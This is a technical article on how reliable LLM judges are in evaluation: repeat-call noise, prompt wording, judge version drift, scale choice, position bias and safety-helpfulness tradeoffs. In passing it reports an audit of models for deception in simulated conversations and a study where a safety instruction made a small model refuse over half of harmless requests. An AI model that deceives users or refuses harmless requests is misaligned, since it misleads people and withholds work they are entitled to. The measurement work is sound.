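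*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, repeating the task three times with each model. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing, agreement between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3. Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised accuracy by 2.3, 2.5 and 1.2 percentage points, respectively. Consistency also depended on the task. On MT-Bench comparisons, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

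### When a judge only looks steady

Many developers set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it picks the most probable word at every step. Suppose that at normal temperature a judge would give one response a 4 on 55% of calls and a 3 on the rest, and another response a 4 on 45% of calls and a 3 on the rest. Over many calls, the two responses would average 3.55 and 3.45. At temperature zero, the first would always get a 4 and the second a 3, so the gap would grow from a tenth of a point to a whole point. Repeating the calls would not reveal the problem. Messing also objects that temperature zero hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

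Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the provider's servers can introduce small rounding differences. In Yagubyan's test, flips fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other, but on one question half the verdicts still went against the majority. In the essay audit, the temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge, but changing it moved no judge's average mark by more than 9 points out of 1,000. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a severe judge more consistent, but the judge stays about as severe.

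Haldar and Hockenmaier found that turning off the randomness gave accuracy 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than an average single run with it on, and clearly lower than the majority vote of three such runs.

Caching can also hide variation. Evaluation software often saves the judge's reply to each request and returns the saved copy if the same request comes again. Five "repeats" would then agree perfectly and give an SEM of zero, although the judge had answered only once. To measure repeat-call noise, a developer has to turn caching off.

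Reusing the assistant's saved responses is legitimate, but it leaves out variation in the responses themselves. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) used *ASSERT*, a Microsoft system for auditing AI models, to test GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 simulated conversations. When the same judge scored the same transcripts five times, it rated between 81% and 83% of them as compliant with the rules. When they reran the conversations and scored the new transcripts, the figure ranged from 82% to 87%. The narrower range shows only how stable the judge is, so a developer who reruns the whole evaluation should expect scores to vary more.

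Pairwise judges can be tested on pairs of identical responses, where any verdict other than a tie is an error. Usami and colleagues tested two judges on 102 such pairs, and neither judge ever preferred one copy over the other. This result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.9%.

Identical text is an easy test, though. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers, but it picked a winner in all 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. In 58 of those 60, it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the answers. The second test is closer to the comparison a developer makes, because two versions of an assistant rarely produce identical text.

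### Rewording the judge's instructions

Repeating a call with the same instructions can't show how much their wording matters. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation on the same data. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 versions of the task with three runs of each. The versions differed in whether the model applied both labels in one request, whether it saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it also stated its confidence. For a given model, the typical chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 between runs and 0.76 between versions.

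The gap was much wider in the overall rates. These are the 95% intervals for the share of tweets labelled offensive, as each source of variation is added:

| Variation included | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | ±1.5 |
| + repeated runs | ±1.6 |
| + version of the task | ±11.1 |
| + choice of model | ±12.8 |

People are sensitive to such changes too, but less so. When human raters labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task, their label rates had a standard deviation of about 3 points between versions, compared with nearly 6 for the models. Asking a model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. Reiter and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would repeat its label than of whether people would agree with it. Asking for confidence also raised the rate of offensive-language labels by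 2.3 points.

Safety scores can be at least as sensitive. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero, with 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. The instructions asked the judge either to assess each claim separately or to give an overall verdict, and either gave it an expert persona or didn't. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. The judge labelled six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

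The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 percentage points. For comparison, the ordinary 95% interval from 400 requests is about ±4 points. The swing averaged 13.4 points across the six models and was smallest for GPT-4.1, at 2.1. Most of the variation came from changes that look trivial, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". Rewording within a single combination changed DeepSeek's rate by as much as 20.1 points.

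Most of the swing also came from the 100 copyright requests, where the rate moved by 39.6 points depending on the wording. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. The instructions defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. That definition is hard to apply to a paraphrased song lyric, so small changes in the wording of the instructions could easily decide the verdict. Zhang had no human labels, so could not show which wording was most accurate.

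In Messing's safety analysis, wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, which seems to contradict this. One likely reason is that Messing averaged over three judges. If a new wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the average hardly moves, and the effect appears instead as disagreement between judges about the wording, which accounted for 12.4% of Messing's variance. Zhang used only one judge, so the measured swing would have combined both effects. Reiter and colleagues saw the same pattern directly when showing tweets in groups raised the hate-speech rate for three models and lowered it for four.

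About 94% of Messing's responses were safe, which also left less room for the wording to change the results. Zhang likewise found small swings for GPT-4.1, whose rate could not move much because it had few harmful or borderline responses under any wording.

The measured effect of wording also depends on which rewordings an evaluator accepts as equivalent. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Messing excluded one wording because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. With that version excluded, wording explained 2.7% of the variance. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

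To interpret a small difference between two systems, we need to know how much that difference changes when the judge's instructions are reworded. We can calculate this from Zhang's published rates. Across the 12 sets of instructions, the harmful rates of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of only 2.4, so more than half of the variation cancelled. The remaining variation could still change which model looked more harmful. GLM-5's harmful rate was 7.2 points higher than Sonnet's under one wording and 1.8 points lower under another.

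By contrast, the gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 ranged from 10 to 32 points. Stricter wording flagged many more of DeepSeek's responses but hardly any more of GPT-4.1's, so the shifts in their scores barely cancelled. Two versions of one assistant should usually be more like the first pair, unless retraining was meant to change how the assistant handles borderline requests, as safety training often is.

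A developer can check by scoring both versions under several wordings and calculating the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. Three wordings are too few, as Zhu also warns. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times an estimate based on three wordings. With 12 wordings, the range is 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

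### Replacing the judge

A different model can change the result even with the same instructions. Fogliato and colleagues had three models judge conversations with the same three models. The table gives the percentage of conversations that complied with the rules on deception:

| Judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
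| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

Each judge puts the three systems in a different order. GPT-5.5 and Opus both rank their own model first, but Grok doesn't. Rescoring the same transcripts with one judge moved the rate by only two points, so these gaps are far too large to be noise from repeated calls. The rate also depended on how much evidence the judge needed. When GPT-5.5 judged its own conversations, its rate was about 80% if any plausible evidence of deception counted, and above 90% if only unambiguous evidence did.

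Two judges can also agree on the average while disagreeing about individual responses. On GPT-5.5's conversations, the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges reported deception rates only two points apart, yet they labeled 26 of the 120 conversations differently. At least one judge marked 36 conversations as deceptive, but both marked only 10 of them. Opus more often flagged responses that gave in to pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged plain factual errors. If retraining made the system less likely to give in, Opus's score might rise while GPT-5.5's stayed the same. Matching averages on one version are therefore weak evidence that two judges will measure the same change between versions.

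### New versions of the same judge

Sometimes the judge changes because its provider has released a new version. The essay audit measured this for five pairs of models by having the older and newer model mark the same essays:

| Change of judge | Shift in average mark, out of 1,000 | Same share of a 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.67 |
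| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.10 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.36 |

Relative to the scale, even the smallest shift is as large as the developer's entire fall in helpfulness. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between one year and the next, its average mark would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. The shifts follow no pattern that anyone could correct for in advance, since Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next.

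The judge's correlation with human marks would not have revealed the problem, because correlation ignores any shift that applies equally to every essay. Sonnet 4.6's marks correlated slightly better with human marks than Sonnet 4.5's did (0.53 against 0.51), so a developer who chose judges by correlation would have counted the update as an improvement.

Yang and colleagues call the general problem *evaluator-replacement ambiguity*. When scores change after a switch to a new judge, the new judge may be more accurate or may only have different biases, and you can't tell which from the scores alone. Yang and colleagues also compared successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of judgments and found no reliable change in accuracy in any of nine tests, so a newer judge isn't necessarily better.

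A developer comparing new scores with stored ones from an older judge can expose the shift by having both judges score a fixed set of responses. In the essay audit's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. The developer should collect the old judge's scores while that judge is still available, because providers can withdraw access, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the audit.

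### A ratio or a number of points

An evaluator can report this variation as a reliability coefficient or as an error in points. The clearest warning about the coefficient is Zhu's experiment with science answers, described earlier, in which the judge's marks and the error-free marks both gave about 0.52. For K yes-or-no marks per answer, the formula is:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

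Here $p_j$ is the share of answers that pass checklist element j, and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' total marks. The formula has no term for the judge, so a judge's mistakes can move the coefficient in either direction. When Zhu added random mistakes to the correct marks at the judge's error rates, the coefficient fell to 0.470. The judge's real mistakes tended to occur in the same answers, which made the totals vary more and brought the coefficient back up to 0.522.

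The choice of answers can also hide a large difference between judges. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that was wrong on 10% of elements had a coefficient of 0.451. A judge that was wrong on 20% had nearly the same coefficient, 0.457, because the answers it scored varied more in quality.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* takes a more careful approach, because it varies the judge's instructions. It gives each judge the original instructions and three slightly altered copies, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. It then fits this model:

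$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk}))}$$

The quality of response j, $\theta_j$, is the same under every wording. Each wording p has its own thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ for how good a response must be to score at least k, and its own $\alpha_p$ for how sharply scores rise with quality. This separates the effect of the wording from the quality of the response. The method calculates reliability by dividing the variance of the estimated qualities by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty in the estimates. It sets 0.7 as the minimum reliability for a judge.

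On a set of responses rated for helpfulness, the seven judges had reliabilities between 0.64 and 0.86. Four met the minimum reliability, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o also passed a test of stability across wordings.

The paper's other results show why 0.7 is a poor test of a judge's ability. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether replies in a set of conversations were understandable, but at least 0.70 when rating how engaging replies in the same set were. The low figures probably arose because nearly all the replies were understandable, so a yes-or-no question left little variation to measure. Changing the scale from three points to five also raised GPT-4o's reliability for naturalness from 0.57 to 0.95.

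Yagubyan's coefficients have the same weakness. They were 0.58 for one judge and 0.77 for the other, lower than those of the essay judges, partly because Yagubyan's responses were nearly all good. The scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, with a standard deviation of only about 0.9. If the standard deviation had been 2 and the repeat-call error had stayed at 0.60, reliability would have been 0.91. About half of the gap between the two studies comes from the essays differing more in quality, and the rest comes from the essay judges being less noisy.

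Error in points is therefore more useful for judging small shifts. A reader who knows the number of prompts can compare an SEM of 0.60 directly with a shift in the average. To do the same with a reliability of 0.58, the reader also needs the standard deviation of the scores. For wording and choice of judge, the most useful figure is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions, because it leaves out whatever affects both equally.

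Measuring a judge's error in points also has a weakness, because a useless judge that gave every response a 5 would have an SEM of zero. A reliability coefficient would reveal the problem, since none of the variance in the scores would reflect real differences. Testing the judge on two systems with a known difference in quality, like the positive controls in Kaplan's study, would also reveal it. This second check is better for a developer because the known difference can be about as small as the one in question.

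## Keeping the scale fixed, or comparing responses instead

LLM judges often bunch their scores in a small part of the scale, and a judge that gives every response a 5 is an extreme case. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), language models scored solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, but two Qwen models bunched their scores near 10. Finer steps don't prevent bunching. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), it gave every essay either 3.5 or 7.5. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models instead avoided both ends of the scale.

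Crowding at the top causes a *ceiling effect*. Suppose 300 of the old version's 400 responses already score 5, and retraining improves every response enough to add half a point in the middle of the scale. Only the other 100 scores can rise, so the average goes up by 0.125 instead of 0.5. A rise from 4.7 to 4.8 could therefore be a bigger improvement than a rise from 3.0 to 3.1. Crowding also shrinks the standard deviation of the scores, which narrows the error bar even though the scores no longer reflect differences between the best responses.

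### Tying a score to a level of quality

Nothing in the number 4 says how good a response is. A *scale anchor* supplies that link. (It is unrelated to the importance anchor, which shows whether a difference matters to people.)

Most developers use a rubric, a written description of each score. A helpfulness rubric might give a 3 to a response that answers the main question but omits something the user needs. The judge still has to decide what counts as an omission, and the rubric's layout can affect the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges favour score options at particular positions in the list. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, changing the order of the criteria also shifted the scores. For most models, a few random orderings of the options were enough to reduce the error.

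A developer can also put worked examples in the judge's instructions, such as one response that deserves a 2 and one that deserves a 4, with the reasons for each score. For questions with a correct answer, a reference answer lets the judge check a response without solving the problem itself. Reference answers help less with advice, where two good answers may have little in common.

Rubrics, examples and references define what a score should mean, but they can't guarantee that the judge will apply the scale the same way next month. A developer can check whether it does by having it rescore a fixed set of old responses in every run.

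### Separating judge drift from model change

Suppose the old version averaged 4.1 in January and the new version averages 4.0 in June. The developer saved the January responses, so in June the judge can score exactly the same text again. If the saved responses now average 4.0 as well, the judge has become stricter by a tenth of a point, which accounts for the whole fall. If they still average 4.1, the fall belongs to the new version. In general:

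$$\text{change in the model} = (\text{new}_{\text{June}} - \text{old}_{\text{January}}) - (\text{saved}_{\text{June}} - \text{saved}_{\text{January}})$$

If the saved set contains all of the old version's responses, this means scoring both versions with the June judge and ignoring the January scores, which is the best way to compare two versions. A smaller set is useful for following many versions over a year without rescoring everything.

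The smaller set adds its own error. In simulations, *LLM Judges as Raters* used 100 human-marked essays to correct for the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which had lowered marks by 133 points out of 1,000. The correction removed the false decline on average, but in any one simulation it could be off by about 13 points either way, equivalent to 0.065 on a scale of 0 to 5. This error would raise the developer's minimum detectable difference (MDD) from 0.12 to about 0.14.

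The developer shouldn't wait for the provider to announce a new version before rescoring. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, had a Gemini judge label 150 answers and then relabel them a day later. The researchers had changed nothing, but the judge dropped the label "endorse" from 24 of the 75 answers that had it and added it to none of the others. Random flips would probably have gone in both directions. A Claude judge also relabelled the same answers and dropped none of its "endorse" labels.

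Some products need this check continuously. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the judge regularly rescore responses that people have already labelled, and tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. A decline in the product can't affect that gap, because the responses and labels never change. In tests where the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge's instructions became stricter, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

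Li also shows why a team shouldn't repeat an ordinary significance test after each new score. Every test is another chance of a false alarm, and repeated testing led to at least one false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's method accumulates evidence in a way that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks. But it attributes the change to the judge whenever the product's scores and the fixed set trigger alarms at about the same time, so a real decline that coincided with a judge update could go unnoticed.

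### When the fixed set misleads

The saved responses have to resemble the ones the judge will score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* measured changes between judge versions on 48 selected research proposals and on a larger pool. Gemma 4 appeared 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the selected proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on the pool. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the selected proposals understated the shift, which was 0.45 on them and 0.73 on the pool.

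The Gemma average also hid opposite changes. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the pool and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A developer who had saved responses only from an old, weak version of a model would have corrected a better version's scores in the wrong direction.

The paper proposes checking for three changes in a new judge, in this order:

| Change | Warning sign | What to do |
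|---|---|---|
| The scores stop separating good from bad | More than half the scores are the same number, or clearly good and bad examples score almost alike | Don't use the new judge |
| The order of the responses changes | The two judges' rankings agree less than either judge's ranking does with its own rerun | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Scores move up or down together | The order holds, but over 10% of responses cross the pass mark | Correct the scores using the fixed set |

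Mistral Small 3.2 failed the first check. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still described the faults of each one. Its average score had also risen, and a developer who looked only at averages might have subtracted the rise and carried on, but no correction could have recovered the differences between proposals.

These thresholds are conventions that the researchers chose after seeing much of their data. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to two later pairs of judges, and the diagnoses seemed reasonable, but two pairs are too few to show how often the checks would fail.

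### Correcting a judge against human marks

Rescoring old responses shows whether a judge has changed, but finding out whether it was too harsh to begin with requires people to score some of the responses too. The simplest correction for harshness averages the judge's score minus the human score across those responses, then subtracts that average from every score the judge gives.

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested this on essays not used to calculate the correction. Before correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. It fell to 167 with 10 human-marked essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Matching the spread of the judge's scores to the human marks, as well as their average, reduced it to 154, though the data could not establish which of the two methods was better. A more flexible method that matched the marks percentile by percentile did worse, at 178, because it fitted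 the quirks of the 100 essays.

Most of the error therefore remained. An error of 160 points is equivalent to 0.8 of a point on a scale of 0 to 5. The correction removes a judge's general harshness but not its disagreement with people about particular essays. For the harsh judge mentioned earlier, the correction reduced the share of essays placed on the wrong side of the pass mark from 57% to 26%.

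A judge's severity can also depend on the quality of the work it scores. On average, judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Sorting by an imperfect human mark would produce some of this pattern alone, so the audit repeated the check on English essays with two independent human marks, sorting by one and comparing the judges with the other. Judges still compressed the range on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth. Subtracting one number can't correct a bias that changes with quality, and a correction calculated on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

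A statistical model called the many-facet Rasch model can separate more of these effects. For a rating that rater r gives response i on criterion d, it estimates:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the response, $\rho_r$ is the rater's severity, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to get from score c to the next higher score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by people and, separately, by 17 small open models. Even with severity removed, the two groups' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37. The correlation was 0.69 when the researchers kept only the expert raters and the larger models.

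They also measured how far each summary's ratings still differed from the model's predictions. These differences were almost unrelated between people and judges, with a rank correlation of 0.09. The judges' ratings differed most from the predictions on whether a summary was consistent with its article, while people's differed most on coherence. So even after correction, a developer can't assume that the judge will do well at rating the responses people find easy to rate.

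A judge's severity cancels out when the same judge scores both versions, but stretching the scores to match the human spread changes the difference. Stretching by a factor of 1.5 turns the developer's difference of 0.1 into 0.15, but the error bar grows by the same factor, so the result is no more significant than before.

### The length of the scale

Developers tend to choose between 0–5, 1–10 and 0–100 by habit. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same responses on 13 number ranges, then converted all the scores to 0–100. On Arena-Hard, the responses averaged 97.4 when the judge used 0–5 and 93.3 when it used 0–10. Out of 5, those averages are 4.87 and 4.67, a gap twice the size of the developer's shift. One possible reason is that the judge gives a response with a small flaw 9 out of 10 but rounds it up to 5 out of 5 on the shorter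 scale.

Switching from the 0–5 scale to other ranges moved 19.9% of individual scores by more than 10 points out of 100 on judgment-heavy tasks, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Unusual ranges such as 0.74 to 1.48 had some of the largest effects.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which scale brings language models' scores closest to people's. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales, with fractions allowed on all three. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. This measure counts differences in severity as error.

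This is only weak evidence for the 0–5 scale. The average gap between people's and models' scores was 11.1% of the scale on 0–5 and 12.2% on 0–10, a difference of about a twentieth of a point out of 5. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, the most like ordinary requests for help, people and models agreed best on the 0–10 scale, at 0.570 against 0.517 on 0–5.

The study's comparison of each judge with itself is more useful. If the choice of scale didn't matter, a judge's scores on the three scales would match once converted to the same range. They nearly matched for questions about moral choices, where agreement averaged 0.96, but on MT-Bench it averaged only 0.74.

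Readers still need to compare results reported on different scales. Anand converts a difference by the width of the scale:

$$\text{difference on 0–5} = \text{reported difference} \times \frac{5}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}$$

A gain of 0.2 on MT-Bench's scale of 1 to 10 becomes 0.2 × 5/9, or 0.11, on a scale of 0 to 5. The divisor is 9 because MT-Bench's scale starts at 1. Converting a score instead of a difference requires subtracting the lowest possible score first, so 7.4 becomes 6.4 × 5/9, or 3.56. The conversion preserves the share of the scale that a difference covers, but the result may not match the difference the judge would have reported on the other scale, so a developer who has the responses should rescore them.

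### Changing the whole scoring method

Anand tested a larger change by scoring MT-Bench responses in two ways. One used a generic 0–5 rubric. The other used MT-Bench's own instructions, its 1–10 scale, and reference answers written by GPT-4 for the maths, reasoning and coding questions. This table covers the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges that the two tests had in common:

| | Generic rubric | MT-Bench's own method |
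|---|---|---|
| Share of variance due to systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Highest reliability possible with one judge | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items | 18 | 3 |
| MDD with 30 items and one judge, on a 0–5 basis | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Going from 18 judges to 3 is a large saving, and the new instructions add no cost per call in Anand's accounting. But the error in points hardly changed, as the last row shows. Reliability rose mainly because MT-Bench's own method spread the systems' scores further apart. Anand's figures imply that the standard deviation between systems grew by about 40%.

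For the developer, a quality gap that measures 0.10 with the generic rubric might measure 0.14 with the better method, which is easier to detect but still far below 0.56. Even with unlimited prompts, one judge's MDD would fall only to about 0.42. Anand changed the instructions, the scale and the references at the same time, so it's unclear which change helped.

### Asking which response is better

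A developer who only wants to know which version is better can have the judge compare responses directly instead of scoring them. The judge's severity has no effect on a pairwise judgment, and the judge can choose between two responses that would both have scored 5.

Anand tested this with 12 systems. Four judges compared each system's responses with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. They judged every pair in both orders, then repeated all the comparisons once. The highest reliability possible with one judge rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). With one judge and 24 prompts, reliability was 0.93, compared with 0.46 to 0.74 for pointwise scores on 30 prompts.

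This is partly because the systems' win rates ranged widely, from 10% to 87%. Without the oldest models, reliability was still about 0.86, so pairwise judging does seem better at ranking systems.

It is much worse at detecting small differences. With one judge, the MDD between two systems' win rates against the baseline was 19.1 percentage points with 30 prompts, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. Anand attributes this to small effects and a few hundred yes-or-no outcomes, but the published variances suggest that the judge is the main cause. Disagreement between judges about particular systems makes up over 80% of the error variance at 500 prompts, and it sets a floor of about 9.2 points on the MDD however many prompts are used. Adding a second judge lowers the MDD at 500 prompts to 7.5 points, which is below that floor. The floor is uncertain because it is estimated from only the 11 systems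 left after exclusions, and Anand's other analyses of the same experiment imply floors between about 5 and 13 points.

### Position bias

Pairwise judging is also affected by the order of the responses, an error that separate scoring avoids. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. If two versions are equally good and the developer always shows the new one first, the new one will win about 54% of the time. With more than about 520 prompts, that win rate would be statistically significant even though the new version is no better.

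The developer needs to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Subtracting 8.6 points afterwards wouldn't work, because the advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 points for one of them.

Position matters a great deal when the responses are similar, as they will be for two versions of one assistant. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons at first, but 57% after the researchers held all summaries to about the same length. Position then became the main problem. When judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position even after the summaries were swapped for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually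 favoured the summary next to the article.

A pair like this cancels out when the developer averages the two orders. If this happens with 40% of the developer's 400 pairs, only 240 are left, and one version has to win about 56% of those to exceed noise.

Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and had them assess the summaries on each criterion before choosing. Together, these steps cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Judges will then pick a winner in fewer pairs, but the developer can tell a tie from a preference for whichever summary came first.

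Comparing every version with one baseline can waste more of the data. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. On about 500 prompts, the strongest baseline, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't be used to tell the other models apart. With o3 as the baseline, detecting that one model wins 55% of the prompts that separate it from another would take about 1,370 prompts. With a baseline of middling strength, it would take about 1,010 at best. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing models directly when there are only two or three.

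### What the developer gives up without a score

A win rate measures how often one version is better, not by how much. Suppose average helpfulness falls by 0.1 because 20 of the 400 responses lose two points each and the rest are as good as before. The new version loses 20 comparisons and ties 380, for a win rate of 47.5% if a tie counts as half a win. If the same average drop comes from every response being 0.1 points worse, and the judge can see the difference, the new version's win rate is zero.

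Judges can report the size of a preference, for example by choosing between "slightly better" and "much better". Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that using those answers would cut the number of prompts needed to detect a small advantage from 1,143 to 930. But "much better" then needs its own anchor, for the same reason that a score of 4 did.

Pairwise judgments also can't show whether a response is safe. If both versions explain how to make a weapon and the new one adds a warning, the judge may prefer the new one on harmlessness. The new version could win 60% of such comparisons and still be unfit to release. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how judges grade students' maths, makes the general point that pointwise scoring matters when a result has to be meaningful without a comparison, as a student's grade does. A limit on severe failures also requires judging each response individually,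 so the developer still needs a score or a pass-or-fail label for harmlessness.

The minimal important difference (MID) is also harder to use, because the MID from the anchor study described earlier is in points, which can't be converted to a win rate without knowing how much the score differences vary between prompts. If the differences are normally distributed, an average advantage of 0.1 points gives a win rate of 53% when their standard deviation is 1.2 and 63% when it is 0.3.

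The developer can get around this by showing users a random sample of the pairs in which the judge preferred the old version and asking whether they notice that the new response is worse. If the old version wins 55% of comparisons and users notice a decline in a fifth of the sampled pairs, about 11% of responses have become noticeably worse. The developer can estimate the share that noticeably improved in the same way, using the pairs that the new version won.

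## Telling a safety–helpfulness tradeoff from noise

The developer's new version scored 0.1 lower on helpfulness and 0.1 higher on harmlessness. This is a tradeoff only if the assistant really became both less helpful and safer, and for a related reason. Real tradeoffs do happen, but the same pattern can also come from chance or from how a developer picks versions or scores responses.

### Reasons to expect a real tradeoff

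Refusals are the most obvious source of a safety–helpfulness tradeoff. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, tested a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, with and without a one-sentence safety instruction. The instruction cut compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 13.8%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 11.6% to 19.6%. The researchers then optimised the instruction with an adjustable penalty for its effect on harmless requests. With a very low penalty, compliance with harmful requests fell below 2% and refusals of harmless ones rose above 50%. These shifts are not noise, because they are large and follow the penalty setting.

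There is also a general argument for a tradeoff. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets limits on two harmfulness scores and looks for the most helpful behaviour within them. Tightening a limit only removes options, so the highest achievable helpfulness falls or stays the same. But this applies only to a model that is already as helpful as its level of safety allows. Most models probably aren't, and could become both safer and more helpful.

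Training can also create a conflict. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on separate sets of human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two aims often conflicted. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used the same data to train 54 small reward models, which score responses during training, on helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. On a test where the right choice was an appropriate answer over a needless refusal, the harmlessness-only models chose the answer 6% of the time. Switching off the neurons most active on harmlessness data made these models 12 points less accurate on safety tasks and slightly more accurate on helpfulness tasks.

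Their evidence that joint training does damage is weaker. Of the helpfulness items that at least one single-aim model got right, the jointly trained models got only 57% right, but this figure would be 50% if all three models guessed independently between two responses. In the published accuracies, the jointly trained models also average only about one point below the helpfulness-only models across 17 helpfulness tasks.

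### Two scores moving in opposite directions

If retraining changed nothing, each score is equally likely to rise or fall. If the errors in the two scores are also independent, one score rises while the other falls in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so half of all comparisons between identical systems look like a tradeoff.

If the errors have a correlation of r and follow a normal distribution, the chance becomes:

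$$P(\text{opposite directions}) = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

At r = −0.5 it is two thirds, and at r = +0.5 it is one third.

Chance refusals make the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores negative. Suppose 40 of the developer's 400 prompts are borderline, and the assistant refuses each of them half the time. A refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, while an answer scores 5 and 2. Two sets of responses from the same version will typically differ by four or five refusals, and the set with more refusals will average about 0.045 lower on helpfulness and about 0.034 higher on harmlessness.

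The *halo effect*, in which a judge's general impression of a response colours all its scores, can push the correlation the other way. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured the correlation between a judge's errors on one criterion and its errors on another. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. For trained human raters, it was near zero on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. If the errors in the developer's two averages had a correlation of 0.26, identical versions would still appear to trade one score for the other 42% of the time.

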